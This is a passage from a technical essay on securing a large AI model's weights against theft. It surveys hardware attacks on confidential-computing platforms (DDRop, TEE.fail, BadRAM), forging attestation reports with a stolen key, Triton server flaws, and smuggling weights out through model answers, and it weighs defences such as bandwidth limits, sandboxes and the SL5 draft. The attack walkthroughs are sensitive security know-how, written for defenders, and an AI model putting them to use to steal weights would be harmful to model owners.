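| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Reads and changes guest memory; forges reports | Owners should check AMD's advisories |
| SKYFALL (2026) | SEV-SNP | Samples of a guest's data | Tracked as CVE-2026-40671; owners should check AMD's advisories |

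AMD appears in this table more often than Intel, but that is weak evidence that TDX is safer. AMD published part of its secure processor's firmware in 2023, which makes it easier to study.

### Forging reports on AMD's Milan processors

Line 5 of Alice's release policy requires a minimum firmware version. On AMD processors, a chain of hashes stops old firmware from claiming to be new. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root value $s_{255}$, from which it calculates a value for every lower version:

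$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives only $s_v$, and the key that signs its reports comes from that value. The firmware can compute the values for older versions, but it can't invert the hash to get the value for a newer one.

Shen and Qin recovered the root value on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They first ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in boot code that nobody can change after manufacture. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that store the root value but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to reveal the value. Anyone who has the root value can sign a report for any firmware version.

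AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw that was already public. This is a poor answer because AMD introduced the chain of hashes so that a flaw in old firmware couldn't harm a customer who insists on new firmware, and the attack defeats that purpose. Alice should exclude Milan processors from her policy, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack.

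### Tampering with the memory modules

Physical attacks have become cheap. In 2020, researchers estimated that the equipment for intercepting a server's memory traffic cost around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) intercepted this traffic for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

BadRAM (2024) needed about $10 of equipment. The attacker alters the size information stored on a memory module so that the module appears to have twice its real capacity. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cells, and the attacker can reach protected data through the address that the processor doesn't guard. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work.

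Some of the same researchers built Battering RAM (2025) to get around those fixes. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then begins redirecting addresses. The board costs $50, according to SecurityWeek. It works only with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail, also from 2025, only listen. They exploit the fact that the processor's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value $m$ at the same address $a$ always produces the same ciphertext:

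$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

An observer who doesn't know the key $K$ can still recognise a value that has appeared at that address before. Suppose a signing program picks one of 16 stored values depending on four bits of its secret key. Someone who has recorded the ciphertexts of all 16 can see which one the program reads, and so learns those four bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel signing key by building such a dictionary of ciphertexts. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to prevent this kind of attack, but they read it with the interposer and took signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

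A dictionary is much less useful against the weights themselves. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, each of which holds 16 of Alice's one-byte weights. The number of possible blocks is

$$256^{16} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

so nobody could record them all. This doesn't prove that ciphertext is harmless, though. The timeline in Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in ciphertext.

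### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed these attacks in September 2026. Its interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, uses $159 worth of parts. That price excludes labour and development, but the designs and firmware are public. An attacker can install the board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the equipment for TEE.fail had to slow the memory down.

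The DDRop attack drops selected writes to memory, so the old ciphertext stays in place. The processor later decrypts it correctly because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the encryption to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. On Intel TDX, the attacker drops the writes that should clear a new page table, so the processor uses entries the attacker prepared earlier. A virtual machine under the attacker's control can then access any physical address.

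In TDX's default mode, this also works against other virtual machines. The researchers switched a victim's machine into debug mode, which has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. This would be worse for Alice than a slow leak, because the plaintext would include the data key, any weights still in the guest's page cache and probably the session keys for her GPUs. The attacker could use those session keys to decrypt any data passing between the GPUs and the processor, without breaking the GPUs themselves.

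TDX also has an optional, stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. Keysight (2025) reported Intel's position that this mode would deal with the flaw behind the earlier DDR4 attacks. The mode prevents a DDRop attacker from tampering with Alice's virtual machine, but the attacker can still start a rogue one and replace its measurement with that of Alice's approved image. The processor then signs a report containing the false measurement.

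| Attack | Platform | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Vendors' reply and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | $50 | Reading, corruption or replay of protected memory | Out of scope; underlying weakness remains |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | – | An attestation key | Out of scope |
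| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM | Out of scope; no microcode fix possible on current Intel processors |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged measurements; less on AMD | Out of scope; no simple software fix |

Any serious thief can now afford these attacks but still needs physical access to the server. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software.

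### Why a stolen attestation key is so valuable

Suppose an attack gives someone one 4 KB page of Alice's memory. Her weights fill about 244 million such pages:

$$\frac{10^{12}}{4096} \approx 2.4 \times 10^8$$

A single page of weights is almost worthless. An attestation key is much smaller than a page, but it can bring in the whole model:

1. The thief gets the key out of a genuine processor. This can be any processor that Alice's policy accepts, including one the thief bought.
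2. On an ordinary machine with no protection, the thief writes a report that contains Alice's approved measurement, the random number from her key service and the thief's own public key.
3. The thief signs the report with the stolen key. Since the manufacturer certified that key, Alice's key service accepts the signature.
4. The key service encrypts the data key for the thief's public key and sends it.
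5. The thief decrypts a copy of the weights file.

Nobody has touched Alice's server. If the GPU checks also pass, her whole policy is satisfied, because everything else it checks about the machine relies on the signature. As Keysight points out, a verifier cannot detect that a signature comes from a compromised key. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft. With DDRop there is no stolen key to revoke, because the processor signs the false report itself.

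Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched and trusted platform, so insisting on the latest updates wouldn't have helped Alice.

### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA's GPUs

The researchers showed that a machine could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as its own. They didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read its protected memory, although SecurityWeek's statement that the stolen keys can be "leveraged to compromise" NVIDIA's confidential computing could suggest that they broke into one.

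Normally, the measured software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's attestation report comes from the GPU attached to it. Because Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could run any software they liked, including software that skipped this check. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

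Eight valid GPU reports therefore give Alice little extra protection once someone can forge the processor's report. The thief needs access to genuine GPUs in confidential mode, which anyone can rent, but doesn't have to run Alice's weights on them.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier statement on such attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer a year later.

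The vendors have a reasonable case. AMD listed the exclusion in its technical paper on SEV-SNP in 2020, long before these attacks. Both companies designed their server products for data centres, where the operator is responsible for physical security. They also gave up some protection to support more memory. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported at most 512 MB, less than a thousandth of the size of Alice's model. The server version supports up to 1 TB.

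Cloud providers can add that their customers already rely on them for physical security. Rezabek et al. (2026) write that in a conventional cloud, one company usually supplies the hardware, manages the host and operates the virtual machines, or several companies share these roles under contracts with legal recourse. They describe the boundary between host and guest there as internal rather than adversarial. A technician who fits an interposer would be acting against the provider and risking prosecution.

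The disagreement is about whom the customer is trying to keep out. If Alice worries about a dishonest remote administrator or an intruder who has broken into the host, the exclusion matters little, because neither can reach the memory modules. If she worries about the provider itself, the exclusion removes much of the protection she thought she was buying. Unmitigated Risk says the industry markets its products with the promise that even the infrastructure provider can't access a customer's data, and points out that providers have physical access to every server they run. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as threats. A good contract with the provider would protect Alice less against a court order than against a rogue technician.

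### ANSSI's verdict

ANSSI goes further than the critics of the physical exclusion, because it considers confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator's targeted, active attacks even when they come through software. Its reasons are that researchers have regularly bypassed these protections for ten years, that there are too many known vulnerabilities to guard against effectively, and that none of the main platforms has been through a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international certification for security products.

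ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential VMs wherever they are available. It calls them a net benefit in most cases, because they make it harder for someone with administrator rights to read memory or for another tenant to exploit side channels. It also expects providers to install firmware fixes as soon as they come out.

These positions are compatible. On an ordinary host, an administrator can copy Alice's weights with standard tools in the time it takes to write a terabyte to disk. On a confidential host, the same administrator needs an attack that works on that particular processor and firmware. That would deter many curious or opportunistic administrators, but someone determined to steal a model worth billions could wait for the next attack to be published.

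ANSSI published its paper on 1 October 2025, four weeks before the vendors' replies to TEE.fail. The attacks of 2026 have strengthened its case. DDRop and Mior each let an attacker read protected memory and forge reports, and Mior does it without any hardware. Alice should therefore treat a TEE as a way to make theft slower and riskier, and should not place her weights with a provider she distrusts just because its machines pass attestation. A TEE can leave her worse off if she trusts it enough to use a host she would otherwise have avoided.

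### Compared with escaping from a sandbox

Researchers publish an attack on a TEE when it lets the host read the guest. With a container, gVisor or a micro-VM, the host can always read the workload, so nobody would publish that as a flaw. The long list of attacks on TEEs therefore doesn't show that a confidential VM is less secure than an ordinary one.

The TEE also compares well when the attacker is another tenant, because it is a second barrier after the sandbox. PwnEscape, for example, could leak the host's memory to a guest, but it should have exposed a confidential VM's private memory only as ciphertext. After escaping the sandbox, Bob could still try a software attack that the provider hasn't patched against, but he couldn't fit an interposer without physical access to the server.

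Repairs to sandboxes and TEEs also differ. A provider can fix a sandbox escape with a new kernel and a reboot, but Alice can't reliably check from outside that it has. A fix to a TEE's firmware raises the version number in the signed report, so her key service can verify it, except on processors like Milan where someone can forge the number. Fixing weaknesses in the memory encryption itself may require new processors.

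### Where a secure building helps

A TEE and a guarded building make up for each other's weaknesses. The building keeps people away from the memory modules, and the TEE limits what administrators can do remotely. Let $q_s$ be the probability that an attack through the host's software succeeds, and $q_p$ the probability that a physical attack does. If the two are independent, someone who can try both succeeds with probability

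$$q = 1 - (1 - q_s)(1 - q_p)$$

With invented values of 5% for $q_s$ and 90% for $q_p$, this comes to 90.5%. In a building where nobody can tamper with the server, $q_p$ is zero and the result falls to 5%.

This works best in Alice's own data centre, where she decides who may enter and can require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server. In a rented cloud, the building protects her from outsiders and from most of the provider's staff, but not from the provider's management. She also has to consider servers in transit, because someone could fit an interposer before delivery.

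Guarding Alice's machines is not enough if her key service accepts any genuine processor, because a thief can attack one at home and use its key to forge a report requesting Alice's key. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest approving only individual processors known to be in secure places, so that a forged report from any other processor would fail. A less strict option is to check that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also takes this approach.

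Even a correct check may not establish which machine receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted network connection. An attacker can let the client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Alice should have experts review the protocol her key service uses, even if every signature check is correct.

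Building security can't restore the guarantee when Alice installs her model on a customer's premises. The customer administers the host, controls the door and can work on the server for months unobserved, so the person responsible for preventing a physical attack is also the one most able to carry it out. Approving individual processors doesn't help either, because the customer has the approved processor. Alice could seal the server and inspect it from time to time, but by the time she finds signs of tampering, the weights may already have been stolen. If she wouldn't trust the customer with a copy of the model, she should keep the weights in a building she trusts and let the customer send requests over the network.

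## Limiting theft by code that may read the weights

A thief who takes over Alice's model server can send the weights out over the connection it uses to answer users, because the server already has them in memory. The thief doesn't have to escape from a sandbox or break a TEE. NVIDIA excludes flaws in the model server from the protection it claims for its confidential mode, and no sandbox can withhold the weights from a program that needs them to work. Alice can still make a takeover less likely and slow the copying if one happens.

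### Flaws in NVIDIA's Triton

Triton, NVIDIA's open-source model server, runs models from many AI frameworks, using a component called a backend for each. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of flaws in the Python backend that could let anyone who can send it requests take over the server without logging in.

The Python backend consists of two processes, one that handles requests and one that loads and runs the model's code. They exchange data through a region of shared memory whose name should stay private. The chain had three steps:

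1. A very large request could cause an error, and the error message sent back to the user contained the region's name.
2. Triton lets users name a shared memory region for their own inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. It didn't check whose region it was. An attacker could therefore name the private one, then read and change its contents with ordinary requests.
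3. The private region also held control data that the backend trusted, including pointers to other memory. By altering this data, an attacker could corrupt the server's memory and eventually run their own code.

Wiz withheld the details of the last step and lists model theft among the possible results. NVIDIA published fixes in version 25.07 on 4 August, 81 days after receiving the report. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the main flaw as an out-of-bounds write, in which a request could make the backend write outside the memory meant for it.

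Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write in the messaging between Triton's processes. Exploiting it also requires no login, and an attacker who combines it with other flaws can run code as root. Both entries refer to the same NVIDIA bulletin, so they may describe the same flaw.

A sandbox would have helped protect the host and any other models on it, but not the weights that Triton had already loaded.

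A TEE would have helped even less, because the attacker's code runs inside its boundary. Attestation wouldn't reveal the takeover either, because this attack changes the memory of a program that is already running, so a new report would still match Alice's approved image. Afterwards, attestation can show that a restarted server runs the fixed version.

### Less code, and only signed code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise building the image up from an empty one to minimize third-party software. They also see unnecessary network ports and flaws in any code that interprets outside data as risks. Such code includes the small programs that look up network addresses or contact the key service, because a malicious host could send them replies crafted to exploit such flaws.

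They also recommend a generic loader that contains nothing specific to one model. The same loader can then run many models and rarely has to change, which makes a thorough audit more worthwhile.

Removing code from an existing server takes some care. Wiz points out that several of Triton's other backends depend on the Python one, so the Triton flaws can matter even to an operator who serves no Python models. An operator can more easily do without the option for users to name shared memory regions if all users connect over the network, since they have no memory on the server to share.

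Alice can also require a valid signature on all code before it runs, so that a thief can't simply install a program that copies the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for every system with direct access to the weights, and requires testing the code before anyone signs it. The document is a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level.

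Signatures don't help if the approved program has a flaw. The vulnerable version of Triton was NVIDIA's own release, so Alice would have had good reason to approve it. An attacker who controls an approved program may also be able to misuse its existing functions. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually authorised GPU operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest two possible remedies. One is a research design in which the accelerator's firmware attests to the sequence of tasks. The other is to allow only GPU programs that someone has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

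### Separating request handling from the weights

Most of a model server's code doesn't need the weights, so an operator could split the server into a front end and a worker. The front end handles web connections, logins and uploaded files, and converts text into tokens. The worker holds the weights, and receives and returns lists of token numbers. If the two run on different machines, an attacker who takes over the front end can read prompts and answers and query the model, but needs a second flaw, in the much smaller worker, to reach the weights.

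Triton shows that having two processes isn't enough. Its Python backend already had two, but they shared memory that both could write to, and they trusted what they found there. Alice's worker should copy each message into its own memory before checking it. If her model has 200,000 tokens, the worker can reject any token number outside that range and any list that is too long. Images are harder because the code that decodes them is complicated, so the front end can decode them and pass on plain pixel values.

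Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a similar principle at the edge of the TEE. In their design, the program inside can communicate only through one predefined tunnel, and a list determines which services it can reach. They warn that such lists may be too permissive or out of date. If users encrypt their prompts so that the host can't read them, Alice's front end has to decrypt them and therefore needs to run in a TEE too. This should be a different TEE from the one that holds the weights, or the front end's code will again run alongside the weights.

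### How long a terabyte takes

While it loads, the worker has to contact the storage service and the key service. Alice can close both routes afterwards and leave only the connection to the front end. She can't close that one, but she can limit how much data goes out through it. For weights of $S$ bytes and a limit of $r$ bits per second, copying takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 1 TB |
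|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |

With a limit of 1 Gbit/s, the thief could copy the weights overnight. At 10 Mbit/s, Alice's staff have about a week to notice the theft. At 100 kbit/s, the limit may protect her even if nobody notices, because she will probably have replaced the model before the thief has copied all of it.

How low she can set the limit depends on her users. Suppose the worker writes 5,000 tokens per second for all of them together (an illustrative figure), and each token is about four bytes of text:

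$$5{,}000 \times 4 \times 8 = 160{,}000\ \text{bit/s} = 160\ \text{kbit/s}$$

With a limit of 160 kbit/s, copying 1 TB of weights would take about 1.6 years. But many services send each token separately, wrapped in formatting, as soon as the model produces it. At 200 bytes per token, the same answers need 8 Mbit/s, and a limit that high would allow the weights to be copied in under 12 days. Alice can avoid this by placing the limit between the worker and the front end and having the front end add the formatting.

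The limit must not depend on the worker's software, which the thief may control. A network device outside the host is a better place to enforce the limit, which then still applies if the thief escapes the sandbox.

### What makes theft faster

These times assume that the thief wants an exact copy and has only one route. If compression reduces the data to a fraction $f$ of its size, and the thief has $n$ routes with a separate limit of $r$ on each, the time becomes

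$$t = \frac{8Sf}{nr}$$

A thief can compress the weights by rounding them. Operators often run models at four bits per weight to save memory, usually with a modest loss of quality, so a four-bit copy of Alice's model, half the size of her one-byte version, could still be valuable.

A thief can save even more time by using several routes at once. If Alice runs the model on ten machines, each limited to 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them can take a different part of the weights from each. Together with the rounding, this reduces the time needed to steal the weights from 9.3 days to about 11 hours. Alice should therefore limit the combined rate for the whole group of machines, including logs, performance data, backups and address lookups, because any of these could carry weights.

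A thief could also steal weights through the model's answers by opening an account, asking for long answers, and having the compromised worker send pieces of the weights instead. The amount of traffic would look normal. Monitoring might catch answers that are obviously not text, but the thief could hide the data in ordinary-looking sentences, which would each carry less. A limit on outgoing data still works against this if it covers the answers and Alice keeps it close to what her users need.

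The data key is so small that no practical bandwidth limit would prevent its theft. At 100 kbit/s, a thief could send it out in under three milliseconds, and could download the encrypted file from cloud storage, where the server's limit doesn't apply. The loader should therefore erase the key from memory before the server accepts its first request, and Alice should restrict access to the file even though it is encrypted.

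Small models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A model with seven billion parameters, at one byte each, takes six and a half days to send out at 100 kbit/s. If Alice made a model by adjusting a public one, the thief needs only the differences, which may be much smaller than the full weights.

### Limits at Anthropic and in the Security Level 5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had begun limiting outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary and more experimental than the rest of its over 100 new security controls. The report doesn't give a rate. Anthropic aims to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's systems. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual.

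Setting the limits also required Anthropic to find out what data leaves its systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company could get this benefit even if its limit were still too high to stop a theft. But Anthropic's limits were part of a security standard that doesn't try to stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders, so they don't show how well the method works against the most capable thieves.

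Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit theft by code that may read the weights. Their draft puts all systems that need the weights into a "weight enclave", here meaning a separate network in a single building, not a TEE. Hardware limits the rate at which any data can leave this network. Anything too large for the limit, such as a copy of the weights for another site, has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves operators to choose a rate that suits the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

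The draft's main assumption is that the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Where it isn't, operators need other controls. They can also reduce the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results inside the enclave.

Alice can't adopt the whole design, because it prohibits connections to outside networks and she sells answers to the public. She can still use hardware to limit the data rate between her worker and her front end. A low enough limit protects the weights even if nobody detects the theft, unlike one that mainly gives staff time to react. If Alice replaces her model after a year, a thief who started copying the weights at 100 kbit/s on the first day would have about 39% of them.

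### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) aims to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Model servers normally store weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in layer order. Someone who obtains the raw contents can use this layout to work out which numbers belong together.

CloakLM is a modification of vLLM and PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to manage GPU memory. It does three things:

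- It fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying GPU memory over the link and makes the real transfers harder to pick out.
- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across GPU memory, and can rearrange them while the model runs. The GPU's page tables keep track of them, so the server can use the same addresses as before.

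The defense is meant to stop attackers outside the serving system, who may have tapped the PCIe link or may control another machine or GPU that can reach the GPU's memory. They see raw data but not the page tables. Jain and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the drivers and the model server are all trustworthy.

Tests of CloakLM used L40S GPUs and models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges backed by contiguous physical memory from 91% to 2%. An attack on a memory dump reconstructed 11 GB of weights in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB in that time with it. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

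A second test used software to imitate a tap on the PCIe link, because a real tap needs special hardware. The attack tried to reconstruct a small image classifier. Its copy was about 90% accurate without CloakLM and 50% accurate with it, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

The researchers found no measurable slowdown in answering requests when CloakLM rearranged the pages at most about once every 1,000 steps. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for the 30-billion-parameter model. If the delay grows in proportion to model size, Alice's trillion-parameter model would take almost 20 minutes longer to load, though parallel loading on eight GPUs might reduce this.

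These tests show that CloakLM defeats two known attacks, but they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The attack on the memory dump mostly tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave the right output. Each page still contains up to a million 16-bit weights in plaintext, and a better attack might match pages by statistical patterns in those numbers. Jain and colleagues say that CloakLM succeeds if reconstructing a model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. The failure of an attack after eight hours is far from proof of that. They acknowledge that determined attackers may find a way around their method.

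CloakLM may be worth using on rented GPUs that have no confidential mode, where it adds some protection against a tap or a neighbouring machine. It can't stop the provider's administrator, who can read the page tables. It also can't stop a thief who has taken over the model server, because the server has to find every weight to use it, and the thief can read the weights through the same addresses.

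## Combining the layers and checking the result

Alice can run her model server in a sandbox inside a confidential VM. The sandbox restricts the server, and the VM keeps the host's administrator out of the server's memory.

The sandbox then depends on the guest's kernel instead of the host's. With gVisor, for example, the Sentry makes its calls to the guest's kernel, and a thief who escapes gVisor is still inside the confidential VM. Micro-VMs are rarely an option because they need nested virtualization, which confidential VMs usually don't offer. The provider should also keep its own sandbox around the whole VM, because a TEE doesn't protect the host from Alice's code.

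The inner sandbox can close network routes and block the server's access to the attestation device. The second restriction matters even after the loader has erased the data key, as it should. A thief who controls the server and can request a new attestation report from the processor could go through key release again. The report would still match Alice's policy, so her key service would send the thief the key. A sandbox that hides the attestation device prevents this. On Intel TDX, the loader can also extend one of the measurement registers as soon as it has the key. If Alice's policy checks that register, every later report from the same machine fails.

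### Three designs built to protect users

Edgeless Systems runs the model server under gVisor inside a confidential environment. Model servers such as vLLM and Triton change so often that the company considers it impractical to review each version and include it in attestation. Instead, it runs the server unreviewed and lets it reach only the GPU and a proxy that encrypts all communication. The server therefore can't leak a user's prompt by writing it to the disk, the network or unprotected memory. The company's description of the sandbox contains no measurements.

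Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, go further and distrust the guest's kernel as well. They built their prototype for Intel TDX, and it needs no changes to the provider's hypervisor. It works like this:

1. The boot firmware and a small program called the monitor start first, and attestation covers both.
2. The monitor scans the guest's kernel for a short list of sensitive instructions, such as those that change how memory is mapped or request an attestation report. It refuses to start a kernel that contains any of them. The kernel has to ask the monitor to carry out these operations.
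3. Each client gets a separate sandbox. All the sandboxes can share one copy of the model, which becomes read-only once the client's data arrives.
4. From then on, the monitor kills the sandbox if its program makes an ordinary system call. A library inside the sandbox provides files, memory and threads instead.
5. Results leave only through the monitor, which pads them to a fixed length and encrypts them for the client. When the session ends, it wipes the sandbox's memory.

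Five test programs ran 4.5–13.2% slower with Erebor than in a confidential VM without it, with a geometric mean slowdown of 8.1%. llama.cpp, running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, slowed the most, partly because its large memory use caused many interruptions that the monitor had to handle. Starting the programs took 11.5–52.7% longer. Eight sandboxes sharing the model needed about 8 GB in total, compared with 36 GB if each had its own copy.

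These figures don't include the cost of the confidential VM, which was 5.5–10.7% of throughput in Chrapek and colleagues' test of a Llama 2 model of the same size. If the two costs simply multiply, the remaining throughput is

$$\frac{1 - 0.055}{1.132} \approx 0.83 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1 - 0.107}{1.132} \approx 0.79$$

so the combination would cost 17–21%. The two groups used different processors and software, which makes this a rough estimate. It also says little about Alice's server, because Erebor doesn't support GPUs. The prototype also used a local stand-in for the network connection to the client, so the measurements leave out the cost of that connection.

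In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) put the sandbox on separate hardware. They think a sandbox that shares a processor with the program it confines can't stop covert channels, in which a program signals to an accomplice through side effects. For example, a program with no network access could overload the machine's memory in a pattern. This would slow other programs' network traffic, and someone watching the network could read the pattern from the delays.

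IOValve's enforcement runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. The card is the machine's only connection to the outside. It fetches data from the host, encrypts it, and sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, with dummy data if the host has nothing to send. An observer sees the same stream whatever the host does. In a test that overloaded the host's memory, the average time for a small network write on an ordinary setup rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, a change an observer could easily detect. With the data in the card's own memory, the average rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

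Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters took 2.1–4.1% longer with IOValve. In a test of batch inference, peak throughput fell by 1.4%. Both tests used only two machines with one older GPU each, so they don't show how the design performs on a large cluster. Lee and colleagues consider it less suitable for chatbots, because prompts and answers vary so much in length that the fixed-size packets would have to be large and often mostly empty.

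With IOValve, the customer rents a whole physical machine instead of using a confidential VM. The card installs the customer's system on it, so none of the provider's software needs to run there. The weights are still in plaintext in main memory, and the design relies on the provider's building to keep people away from the hardware.

### What changes when the weights are the secret

All three designs protect a user's data from the software that processes it. The answers go back to the user who owns the data, so they can contain some of it without harm. When the designs protect model weights instead, the person receiving the answers may be trying to steal the weights. A compromised server in Erebor could put pieces of the model into its answers, and the monitor would encrypt them and deliver them to the thief's account. Alice therefore still needs her limit on outgoing data.

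Covert channels matter less to Alice than to someone protecting medical records. A medical record may be only a few kilobytes long, so a sandbox that protects it has to stop very slow leaks. Leaks that slow could expose Alice's data key, but they would take too long to copy a terabyte of weights.

Alice also shouldn't copy Edgeless Systems' decision to leave the server out of attestation. If her key service doesn't check which server will run, a dishonest administrator could substitute one that sends the weights to an accomplice through its answers. She should include the server in the measured image and accept the work of approving each new version. The sandbox is still useful in case an approved version has a flaw.

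Erebor would need a larger change to protect weights. It treats the shared model as containing no secrets, so its monitor doesn't stop the guest's kernel from moving the model to disk. The monitor would have to guard the model as strictly as it guards the client's data.

IOValve comes closest to what Alice needs when she fine-tunes a model on rented machines. The job involves only machines she has rented, and the card blocks traffic to anyone else's.

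### What the standards ask for

RAND (2024) based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and the experts estimated how feasible each attack method would be for each category. The five security levels correspond to these categories. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional opportunists, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state institutions, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations.

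Level 3 introduces some isolation of the weights, including interfaces that let people use them without being able to copy them. RAND argues this is practical because most uses don't require free access to the whole file. It strongly recommends confidential computing at levels 4 and 5.

The Security Level 5 draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, describes the top-level attacker more concretely, as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if this attacker compromises the host, taps the links, or physically attacks the hardware. The accelerator should treat the host as a separate, hostile machine. It should block the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and encrypt the data again before restoring access.

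The table compares their main demands with NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs.

| Demand on the accelerator | Current NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|
| Run only signed firmware, and attest to it | Yes |
| Decide by itself which memory the host can read | On Blackwell, this depends on a TEE in the processor |
| Encrypt traffic between accelerators | Blackwell does; Hopper doesn't |
| Run only signed programs, including those that do the model's arithmetic | On Blackwell, the check depends on a TEE in the processor |
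| Stop approved operations from leaking data in combination | No mechanism |
| Resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext | Vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise |

The dependence on the processor seems the most serious gap. An attack on the processor's memory, such as DDRop, would probably expose the GPUs' session keys too. If the accelerator controlled access itself and received the weight key directly, that attack would yield only encrypted weights. The thief would then have to attack the accelerator, whose memory is usually in the same package as the chip.

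Closing these gaps requires new hardware features, not just a change of settings. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that AI companies need to influence vendors while a chip's architecture can still be changed. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier AI companies don't reach level 5. Anyone who claims to run a model at that level today should have to explain how they deal with each gap in the table.

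### A laboratory's own data centre

Suppose Alice's company runs its most valuable asset, a trillion-parameter model, in its own building. The attackers are users who exploit the server, intruders in the company's network, dishonest administrators, and possibly a state that recruits staff or tampers with deliveries.

She uses every layer. The front end runs on other machines. On the GPU machine, the worker that holds the weights runs under gVisor in a confidential VM, with all eight GPUs in confidential mode. If gVisor doesn't support her GPUs, she uses a container with strict settings instead. She has her own key service, which accepts only processors she has registered and requires two people to change its policy. A device outside the host limits outgoing data. She also adopts two rules from the Security Level 5 draft. Nobody may write and run code interactively on machines that hold the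 weights, and nobody may be alone in the room with those machines.

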